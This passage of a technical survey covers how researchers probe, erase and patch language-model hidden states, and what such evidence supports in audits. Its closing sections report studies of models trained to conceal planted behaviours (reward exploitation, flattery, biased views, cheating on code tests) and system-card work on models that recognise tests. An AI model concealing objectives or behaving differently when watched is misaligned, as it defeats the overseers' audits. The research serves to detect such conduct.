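| 12 | Attracting magnets | 90.2 | 69.6 |
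| 12 | Random | 92.9 | 90.4 |

The contrast is large and, unlike most evidence for a layer order, comes from changing the model while it runs. But deleting most of the function words at layer 1 is almost the same as deleting them from the sentence. Without "the" or "to", a tagger loses its best clues to whether the next word is a noun or a verb, whichever layer does the tagging. The drop therefore shows that tagging depends on function words early on, but it is weaker evidence that tagging happens in the early layers.

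The geometry also distinguishes only two phases, so it doesn't show an order for parses, entities, roles and coreference. Only the first phase has a clear linguistic pattern, because the late magnets no longer separate function words from content words. Liu and colleagues ran the removal tests only in BERT, so for the newer models the evidence for a link to grammar and meaning is correlational.

### Order without separate stages

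The finding that has held up best is that information that depends on a word and its neighbours usually becomes decodable at lower layers than information that depends on the whole sentence. This order resembles a pipeline's, but we would also expect it from any network that mixes in more context at every layer.

Overlap alone does not necessarily weaken the comparison, because a pipeline also keeps its early results. In Stanford CoreNLP, the tags were still in the shared record after the parser and the entity recogniser had run. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. In English, their linear probes stayed at about 90% to 100% accuracy through all the layers.

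Layers differ from pipeline stages in what they pass on. A pipeline's role labeller receives a finished parse tree, whereas layer 8 of BERT receives the hidden states of layer 7, whose vectors may combine the identity of the words, a settled tag, a provisional entity label and part of a parse. A probe cannot show which of these the layer uses, and experiments that remove information instead of decoding it have given a different order. Nothing marks any layer's result as final, so the entity label that a developer decodes for "toronto" depends on the layer they choose.

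## Whether the model uses the structure a probe finds

A probe may predict word classes or phrase boundaries from BERT's hidden states even if no later computation depends on them. To test whether the model uses a property, researchers can erase it from the hidden states and run the rest of the model. If the output gets worse, the model probably uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Amnesic Probing* on six properties that probes can predict from BERT.

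### Erasing a property

The method starts with an ordinary linear probe for, say, part of speech. The probe relies on certain directions in the space of hidden states, and Elazar and colleagues remove whatever part of each hidden state lies along them. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the edited hidden state is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\, w$$

If $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, then $w \cdot h = 2$, and subtracting $2w = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose dot product with $w$ is zero. The probe can no longer read anything along $w$. Other directions may still carry the same information, so the researchers train a new probe on the edited states, remove its directions too, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). BERT then predicts words from the edited states.

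Removing a large part of a hidden state could harm the predictions whatever that part contained, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the edited model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of label information is enough to explain the damage.

The table shows the results for the last layer of BERT-base, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94.1% for the first three properties and 94.0% for the others, which were tested on a different dataset. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

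| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine word classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse word classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
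| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The probe was 85% accurate at identifying where phrases start, but erasing that information did not harm word prediction. Erasing coarse word classes such as noun and verb cut prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random removal cut it only to 89.7%. Both properties can be decoded from the last layer, but only word class appears to be used there. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer needs them.

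The result for dependency labels is weak evidence, though it looks the most dramatic. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so INLP had also erased other information. The labels also name only the type of a link, such as subject or object, so the experiment did not test whether BERT uses the tree itself, meaning which word depends on which.

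The table can't be used to rank the properties by importance either. Each round of INLP removes one direction per label, so removing a property with 41 labels takes far more out of the hidden state than removing one with two. Ranking the six properties by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues make no claims about relative importance. They report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and damage, but with only six properties, even a fairly strong correlation could have gone undetected.

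They also repeated the test with the word hidden, which is how BERT learned to predict words. Erasing coarse word classes lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it to 54.6%. Phrase boundaries now seemed to matter slightly. Erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it by about half a point or less. A property that looks unused in one task may have a small use in another.

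The errors also make sense linguistically, because without word-class information BERT often predicted a noun or verb where the sentence needed a function word. Removing that information lowered its accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

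### Erasing word class at each layer

When researchers erase a property at an earlier layer, the later layers continue from the edited states, so researchers can measure the depth at which the model uses the property. Elazar and colleagues compared this measure with the claim that BERT's layers follow the order of the old pipeline. When the word was visible in the input, word class mattered most near the top, at layer 11 of 12. Erasing it there lowered accuracy at predicting words by 41 points, although probes could predict word class with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. Entities also mattered most at layer 11, which fits the pipeline claim better because that claim places entities later than word classes.

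BERT can recover some of the information that INLP removes. INLP removes only what a linear probe can detect, so later layers may reconstruct the labels from what remains. After removal at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points below after removal at higher layers. A small effect from removal at an early layer could therefore mean that BERT recovered the information, and part of the peak in the effect near the top may be because fewer layers were left to recover it.

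The pattern changed when the word was hidden. Word class mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, and when the researchers erased it at layer 2, later layers never recovered it well. BERT can probably look up the class of a visible word again at many points, but it has to work out the class of a hidden word from the context. Entities mattered most at layer 4 and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. Apart from the second peak for word class, this is closer to the pipeline order.

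### Removing less of everything else

In 2025 Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the test with two more precise ways of erasing a property. Mean projection needs no repeated training. For each label $c$, it removes the direction from the average hidden state of all other words to the average for words with that label:

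$$w_c = \mu_c - \mu_{\text{rest}}$$

This removes one direction per label, or 41 for the dependency labels instead of more than 700. LEACE also removes one per label, and it provably erases everything a linear probe could use. The table gives word accuracy after each removal, then after removing the same number of random directions. The word was visible, and accuracy was 94.1% before removal.

| Method | Dependency labels | Fine word classes | Coarse word classes |
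|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, rerun | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the rerun of INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so this test could not show that BERT used them. With mean projection and LEACE, random removal had almost no effect, while targeted removal did clear damage for all three properties. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back, accuracy recovered to about 97%, compared with 87% for dependency labels after INLP.

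The more precise methods therefore strengthen the case that BERT uses dependency labels and word classes, but they make the effects look much smaller. Erasing coarse word classes lowered accuracy by 32 points in the original study, but by only 7 or 4 points with these methods. Most of the original drop probably came from other information that INLP removed along with the labels. The remaining drop was again mainly on function words. Accuracy on determiners fell by 68 points with either method, while accuracy on verbs did not change.

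The rerun omits phrase boundaries and entities because their data were not available. The finding that phrase boundaries are decodable but unused therefore still rests on INLP. This is less of a problem than it would be for a positive result, because INLP removes too much and so should exaggerate any harm, yet removing phrase boundaries caused none.

### Probe scores and grammatical performance in 32 models

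If a recovered tree reflects the grammar that a model relies on, models with better trees might also make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and RoBERTa. They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

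For each model, they trained a structural probe at every layer, chose the best layer on newspaper text, and measured the share of true tree links (UUAS) that the probe recovered from the grammatical BLiMP sentences. They then fitted a straight line across the models:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{UUAS} + \text{error}$$

The slope $\beta_1$ was 0.133, so a model whose probe scored 10 points higher was on average only 1.3 points more accurate. The adjusted $R^2$ was 0.049, meaning the probe scores accounted for about 5% of the variation between models. This slight relationship could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.117$). A variant of the structural probe gave a similar result, and a probe that predicts which word each word depends on showed no relationship.

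Among individual kinds of grammar, structural-probe scores predicted accuracy only for anaphor agreement, as in the "themselves" example. For subject-verb agreement, where a tree ought to help, the slope was slightly negative and not significant. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even the one positive result because of a control probe they had trained to recover distances between word vectors that contain no context. Its score significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, a grammatical task that should have been unrelated. A single correlation among many tests may therefore be weak evidence about syntax.

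They also looked at individual sentences, using two hard test sets on subject-verb agreement and two on long-distance links such as those in questions. For each sentence, they checked whether the probe found the critical link, for example between subject and verb, and whether the model got the pair right. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, which is roughly what we would expect if they were unrelated. For example, if a probe finds the link in 70% of sentences and the model is right in 70%, the outcomes would match by chance in $0.7 \cdot 0.7 + 0.3 \cdot 0.3 = 58\%$ of sentences.

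These results are a strong reason not to substitute a probe score for a test of a model's grammar, but they do not show that any particular model ignores its tree. The correlation could be weak even if every model used its tree. Probe scores may differ because some models store their trees in a form that a linear probe reads more easily, while training data and size affect accuracy in other ways. With 32 models, many of them close relatives, the comparison could also miss a modest relationship. The sentence-level test comes closer to testing individual models, but a missed link may be the probe's error rather than the model's. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene inside the models, so they could not directly test whether the models use their trees. Graichen and colleagues found such interventions in only 19% of the work on grammar they reviewed.

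### A direction that changes the verb

Subject-verb agreement also provides one of the clearest positive cases. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, searched Google's Gemma 2B for the parts that make it choose "has" after a singular subject and "have" after a plural one. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, with "executive" in one and "executives" in the other, for example.

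Their main tool was activation patching. They ran both sentences through the model, copied one component's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the verb that fits the first sentence. At the position where the model predicts the verb, one attention head in layer 13 had by far the clearest role. Its outputs separated into singular and plural along a single direction. A neuron in the same layer's feed-forward network responded to this signal. It took positive values for plural subjects, which raised the probability of "are" and "were", and negative values for singular subjects, which raised the probability of "is", "has" and "was".

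They then altered the signal directly. If $a$ is the head's output and $d$ is the number direction, the altered output is

$$a' = a \pm \alpha\, d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Adding the direction made the model prefer a plural verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it did the reverse. They had found $d$ in English sentences, but it also flipped the verb in Spanish ones, while the model's other leading predictions stayed mostly the same. That makes it unlikely that the change simply disrupted the model.

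Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb, but fully reversed it only for plural subjects. The study covers two related languages, one model family, and forms of "to be" and "to have".

The recovered structure also contains much less information than a parse. The direction holds the subject's number, but the model has to identify the subject among the other nouns before it can set the direction correctly. The intervention shows that the model uses the result, but not whether it identified the subject using anything like a tree.

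Newer work suggests that the mechanism extends beyond Gemma. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched attention heads in five families of models and 29 languages. For each head, they measured how much of the preference for the right verb form a patch restored:

$$M = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

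Here $\Delta$ is the model's score for the right form minus its score for the competing form. If $\Delta$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the run with the wrong subject and 1 after the patch, then $M = 3/6 = 0.5$, so patching the head restored half of the preference.

Within each model, the heads that mattered were similar across languages whose verbs change with the subject, and less similar in languages such as Chinese, whose verbs don't. English marks agreement mainly in the third person singular, and that is where it most closely resembled the first group. But the prompts asked the model to conjugate a verb for a given pronoun, so it never had to find the subject among several nouns. Gidi and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they learned which heads take part in successful agreement but little about why agreement fails.

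### Swapping internal states to test an algorithm

Patching a head shows that one component matters, whereas causal abstraction tests whether the network as a whole carries out a particular algorithm with particular intermediate steps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain the method with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second.

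A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ records whether the first two objects are the same, $B_2$ records whether the last two are, and the answer is yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. If the base input is circle, circle, star, square, then $B_1$ is "same", $B_2$ is "different", and the answer is no. Now $B_1$ is replaced with its value from a second input, the source, whose first two objects differ. Both variables are then "different", so the algorithm answers yes.

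The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, copying the part of the hidden state that supposedly stores $B_1$ from the source run into the base run. If the network also switches to yes, the result supports the proposed algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. A researcher could test a proposed language pipeline in the same way, by swapping in the parse of another sentence and checking whether the semantic roles change as the new parse requires.

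This test is much more demanding than probing because the network has to respond correctly to every value of $B_1$ in combination with many values of everything else. The test also allows for errors. Geiger and colleagues argue that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. If a network treats two different objects as the same and then gives the wrong answer, a faulty $B_1$ would explain the mistake.

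The difficulty is finding where the network stores $B_1$. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, which are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so those two units together store $B_1$. Training rarely produces anything so tidy, because it spreads information over many units. Researchers therefore first transform the hidden state with an invertible mapping $\phi$, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform the result back:

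$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})_{B_1},\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\,\big)$$

The standard method, distributed alignment search, uses a rotation for $\phi$ and trains it until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. A rotation was enough to find the two-variable algorithm in a network trained on the pairs task. But because the mapping is trained, part of the success may come from the mapping itself, as with a trained probe.

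### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this worry is justified for unrestricted mappings. If $\phi$ can be any invertible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, under four other assumptions. These are that the possible inputs are countable, that no two inputs give the same hidden states at any layer, that some hidden state at each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

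The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every hidden state identifies its input, a sufficiently complex mapping can in effect identify both inputs after a swap, look up the answer the algorithm would give, and produce a hidden state that leads the network to that answer. Every swap then succeeds, even though the network never computed the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues describe an older version of this problem in the philosophy of mind. Putnam and Searle argued that if the rules for matching physical states to computational states are loose enough, claims that a system carries out a computation become trivial.

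Sutter and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can find such mappings. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second sentence repeats the first or the second of the two names. They tested it on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. With non-linear mappings, the interchange accuracy was 100% even in untrained models with random parameters. It was also well above chance in the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

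The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex mapping matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. Linear mappings followed the model's progress much more closely, although they too sometimes scored higher than the model on the task. The choice of mapping also mattered in the pairs task, where the two variables appeared easier to find in the first layers than in the third with linear mappings, but not with non-linear ones.

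Allowing only linear mappings is the obvious remedy, but it may miss a real algorithm. Networks may also store information in non-linear form, as the better trees from White and colleagues' non-linear probe suggested. A looser rule will accept false algorithms, and there is not yet a principled way to choose which mappings to allow. Researchers who study probes had the same argument over control tasks and never resolved it.

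Testing on new material offers partial protection. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, it failed, although it had scored perfectly on new sentences with familiar names. This suggests that it had memorised facts about the names rather than found a variable that the model uses. The test data therefore have to differ from the training data in whatever the mapping could have memorised.

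### Linear mappings that join unrelated directions

A linear mapping can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an algorithm that no competent English model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". It still reports linear mappings for Pythia 1B under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number.

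A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the first entry of a hidden state be the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let the second control the verb, which is plural if the entry is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so their states are $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The model never uses gender to choose the verb. Now define new coordinates $p$ and $q$ from the old entries $g$ and $n$:

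$$p = g, \qquad q = n - 2g$$

The state for "man" has $p = -1$ and $q = 1$. Replacing $p$ with the value for "woman", which is 1, and transforming back gives $g = 1$ and $n = q + 2g = 3$, so the verb becomes plural. The mapping has connected a direction that only distinguishes the inputs to one that only controls the output, and the swap makes it look as if the model had done so.

The same thing can happen with a rule that, unlike the gender rule, is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. If so, swapping in the value from $18 + 11$, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a mapping that reliably produced such changes. But when they erased the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%.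 The mapping's dimensions were enough to control the answer, but the model hardly needed them to add. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally use them, but not proof, since models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

They compared the gender and addition cases with ordinary number agreement. In number agreement, the hidden states of singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so the direction that distinguishes the inputs could also be the one that controls the output. In the gender and addition cases, these two directions were at right angles.

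Gemma 2B appears to use its number direction. The same direction separates singular from plural subjects, and altering it changes the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found it by analysing how the head's outputs vary, without training a mapping to produce the effect they wanted, so their method was much less likely to combine two unrelated directions.

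## What recovered structure can support in an audit

Suppose a text-analysis pipeline fails to identify Berlin as the place where the bank hired Anna Weber. A developer who suspects the parse can correct it and rerun the role labeller. If the place now appears, the bad parse caused the error. If it is still missing, the role labeller is also at fault. This test works because the role labeller reads only the shared record, so the parser can affect the answer only through the entries it wrote there.

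In a pipeline, later stages take the parse tree as input, but the later layers of an end-to-end model receive the full hidden states. The model may therefore find where a hiring took place without using the tree that a probe recovers from it. It can answer wrongly even when that tree is perfect, or correctly when the tree is faulty. Correcting the recovered tree doesn't change the answer, because no later layer takes it as input. The same is true of a word alignment extracted from a translation model's attention weights.

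How much an auditor can still learn depends on what they want to know.

### Where an error arose

An auditor can reasonably start by training a probe on each layer and looking for the first layer where the decoded label is wrong. But a wrong label in an early layer may be harmless, because later layers may revise it, as with "toronto" in BERT, or the model may never use it.

An auditor can use activation patching as a check. Suppose the model finds the place when the new employee is "Anna Meyer" but not when she is "Anna Weber". The auditor copies hidden states from the successful run into the failed one, a few positions at a time, and records which copies restore the right answer. Copying every position at one layer would be useless, because the later layers would repeat the successful run exactly.

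A successful patch shows where supplying the right information is enough to repair the answer, but the error may have arisen much earlier. For example, a patch at layer 12 can repair an error from layer 5. A patch also replaces everything at its position, including information unrelated to grammar. The auditor can therefore narrow the error down to a region of the network, but usually not to a single wrong entry, which they could find in a pipeline.

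### Whether a factor influenced a decision

Suppose a lender's model rejects a loan application, and an auditor wants to know whether the applicant's postcode mattered. They can substitute another realistic postcode, leave the rest of the application alone and run the model again. If the decision changes, the postcode influenced it, and the auditor doesn't need to know anything about the hidden states. (If the model picks its words at random, they have to compare many runs.)

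Attribution helps when the input is too long to test every part. A method such as AT2, which learns from ablations which attention heads are useful for attribution, can narrow a long document to a few sentences worth testing. But even a correct attribution explains little. Bastings and Filippova, who recommend saliency methods for attribution, warn that nobody can fully understand a deep network's prediction by looking only at the input words. They also cite evidence that people can make attention maps misleading, so an auditor should be wary of maps supplied by the company under audit.

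A negative result is harder to interpret. If the application also names the applicant's district, the model might get the same information from either source, in which case changing only the postcode would have no effect. The auditor should change both together, but may not know which factors overlap, and with twenty factors there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test.

### Whether a factor can be ruled out

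A lender might claim that its model ignores applicants' ethnic origin. If a probe fails to decode ethnic origin from the hidden states, that doesn't confirm the claim, because the model may store it in a form the probe can't read. Successful decoding doesn't refute the claim either, because the model may not use the information, as amnesic probing suggested for phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer. To rule a factor out by examining the model's internals, the auditor would need a complete account of what the hidden states contain and how the model uses that information.

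Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure how much of the hidden states known features can account for. An ordinary probe predicts a feature from the hidden states, while their encoding probe uses linear regression to predict the hidden states from many features at once. They measure the unexplained variance (UV), then remove one set of features $F$, refit the probe, and see how much the UV rises:

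$$\text{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2, \qquad \text{contribution of } F = \text{UV}_{\text{without } F} - \text{UV}_{\text{all features}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation in the hidden states and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the part that the probe fails to predict. Suppose the UV is 0.50 with all features, 0.53 without grammar and 0.62 without word identity. Grammar then contributes 0.03 and word identity contributes 0.12. Grammar's contribution includes only what the other features cannot predict, so it is not inflated by the fact that "the" is always a determiner.

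Shen and colleagues applied the method to BERT and to the speech model wav2vec2, including a version they had tuned to recognise speakers. In the upper layers of that version, removing speaker identity from the features left almost all the variation in the hidden states unexplained, while removing the speech sounds made almost no difference. Yet an ordinary probe could identify speech sounds from those layers more accurately than always guessing the most common one. A property can therefore be decodable while accounting for almost none of the variation in the hidden states. In BERT, grammar made its own contribution, though a smaller one than word identity.

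Shen and colleagues say that only the gaps between probes are meaningful, so the UV does not measure the share of the model that nobody understands. The unexplained part may come from features missing from their list or from relationships that linear regression cannot capture. The gaps also depend on how much detail the researchers use to represent each feature. When they compressed their word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the measured contribution of words to wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original value.

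A model may also use a feature whose contribution is small. For example, the direction that controls the verb's number in Gemma 2B might account for very little of the total variance. The encoding probe is observational, so it cannot show which parts of the hidden states affect the output.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, looked at the output end of the computation. Before a model produces a word, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. They showed three image-reading models pictures of simple objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image? Reply in one word". They trained probes to recover details of the picture from the hidden states and from the highest logits. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows the average error in counting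 the other objects, where lower is better.

| Detail of the picture | Baseline | Best hidden state | Top 2 scores | Top 30–40 scores | 15 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in question | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Its shape | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Its size | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Number of other objects (error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.84 |

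The top two scores, for "yes" and "no", reveal little about the picture, but 30 to 40 scores reveal the object's colour almost as well as the hidden states do. They also reveal details not mentioned in the question, such as the size of the blue cylinder. Many commercial services show users the top 20 scores. When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated that restriction, the probes did worse but still recovered many details better than chance.

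A lender therefore can't show that its model ignores ethnic origin by pointing out that it answers only a narrow question. But an auditor who decodes ethnic origin from the model's scores has not shown that it affected any decision, because the information may come from the scores of words the model was never likely to choose, which don't affect the answer. The top two scores are more relevant, since a factor can change a yes/no answer only by changing them. Even if a probe of those two scores has low average accuracy, ethnic origin could still have a large effect in a few unusual cases.

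The auditor can still put an upper bound on the influence by running the postcode test at scale. Suppose they change the indications of ethnic origin in 3,000 randomly chosen applications and no decision changes. If the true rate of change were 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing no changes would be $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. They can therefore say with about 95% confidence that such edits change fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions on applications of this kind. This is weaker than ruling the factor out, and it covers only the indications the auditor thought to change.

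### Whether a finding holds on new inputs

Read-outs that work on familiar data often fail on other data. Attention matched word alignments well from English to German but not from German to English, and Sutter and colleagues' non-linear mapping worked on new sentences but not on new names. An auditor should therefore test a probe on data that differ from its training data in the same ways as the inputs it will be used on, such as in language, length or topic.

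A probe can keep its accuracy on new inputs and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose it detects 95% of faulty cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of sound ones (its specificity), and that 1 case in 1,000 is faulty. In 100,000 cases, we would expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 1.9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

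$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound cases, 95% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. In the audit, sound cases are so common that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces most of the alarms, although the probe itself is no worse. It would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half of its alarms there to be correct.

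Such a probe can still help an auditor decide which cases to examine. A case it flags is about 19 times as likely to be faulty as one picked at random, and a case it doesn't flag has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being faulty. If a second check had the same error rates and made its errors independently, about 27% of the cases that both flagged would be faulty. Two probes that read the same hidden states would probably share many errors, so a test of the model's behaviour would be a better second check.

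The sensitivity is often uncertain too. When real faults are rare, researchers may have to measure it on faults they created, and natural faults may look different inside the model.

### Whether the fault can be corrected

In an end-to-end model, the closest equivalent to correcting a pipeline's record is to change the hidden states and run the later layers on the result, as with the number direction in Gemma 2B.

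To show that an edit corrects a fault, an auditor needs to test it on cases not used to design it and check that the model keeps its other abilities. A random edit of the same size provides a comparison. Results can depend heavily on the method, as they did when researchers erased information about word classes from BERT.

Even a successful edit may leave the cause of a fault in place. Later layers can rebuild some of what the edit removes, and the model may have another way to reach the same wrong answer that the test cases did not trigger. Retraining may also leave the cause in place. After either repair, the auditor has evidence that the fault no longer appears on the tested inputs. That may be enough for a narrow use, but it gives less assurance than correcting an entry in a pipeline.

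### Searching for planted behaviours

Searching for an unknown fault is harder than testing a named factor, because auditors have to guess what to look for. Researchers study this by planting a fault and asking others to find it. In the best-known exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams who examined the model without knowing the objective found it. Skilled people can therefore sometimes uncover a concealed objective, but one exercise with four teams cannot measure how much each tool contributed.

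Sheshadri and colleagues ran the comparison on a larger scale. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers gave the investigator one extra tool at a time and repeated the investigation 16 times for each model and tool.

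The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools did not use the model's internals. One used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. This raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools that used the hidden states helped less, and only on some models. They included sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into features that researchers can try to label, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's hidden states in words. These tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, which were best at concealing their behaviour, the tools lowered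 success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points.

Internal evidence clearly helped in one case, a model with a bias against regulating AI. The investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and regulation. However, the investigator found it in 15 using the plain-text tool.

Other runs show how internal evidence can fail. In a model that cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, the autoencoder correctly showed features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Another tool changed the hidden states to make the model more honest, but the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and the success rate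 fell to 22.3%.

These results depend partly on the investigator's ability, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence. The planted behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which leaves unusually clear traces in the hidden states, so natural faults may be harder to find with internal tools.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related experiment with planted biases. Audits without internal tools succeeded more often on models that mentioned their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. The paper also argues that researchers should judge internal tools alongside the model's ordinary answers, because an auditor who can see the hidden states can almost certainly question the model too. Internal evidence therefore matters to the extent that it adds to what the auditor could have learned by asking.

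### Internal evidence in system cards

Some developers now use such evidence in system cards, their published reports on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic uses it partly to investigate whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that does might behave better in tests than in real use, and it may not mention in its answers that it has recognised the test.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has sections on probing the internal signs of test awareness and on inhibiting them. The later card for Claude Mythos follows the same approach, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in the hidden states, then suppressed it to see whether the model's behaviour changed. The second step matters most because it tests whether the model uses the information found in the first. For Claude Opus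 4.6, Anthropic also tried activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model influence one another.

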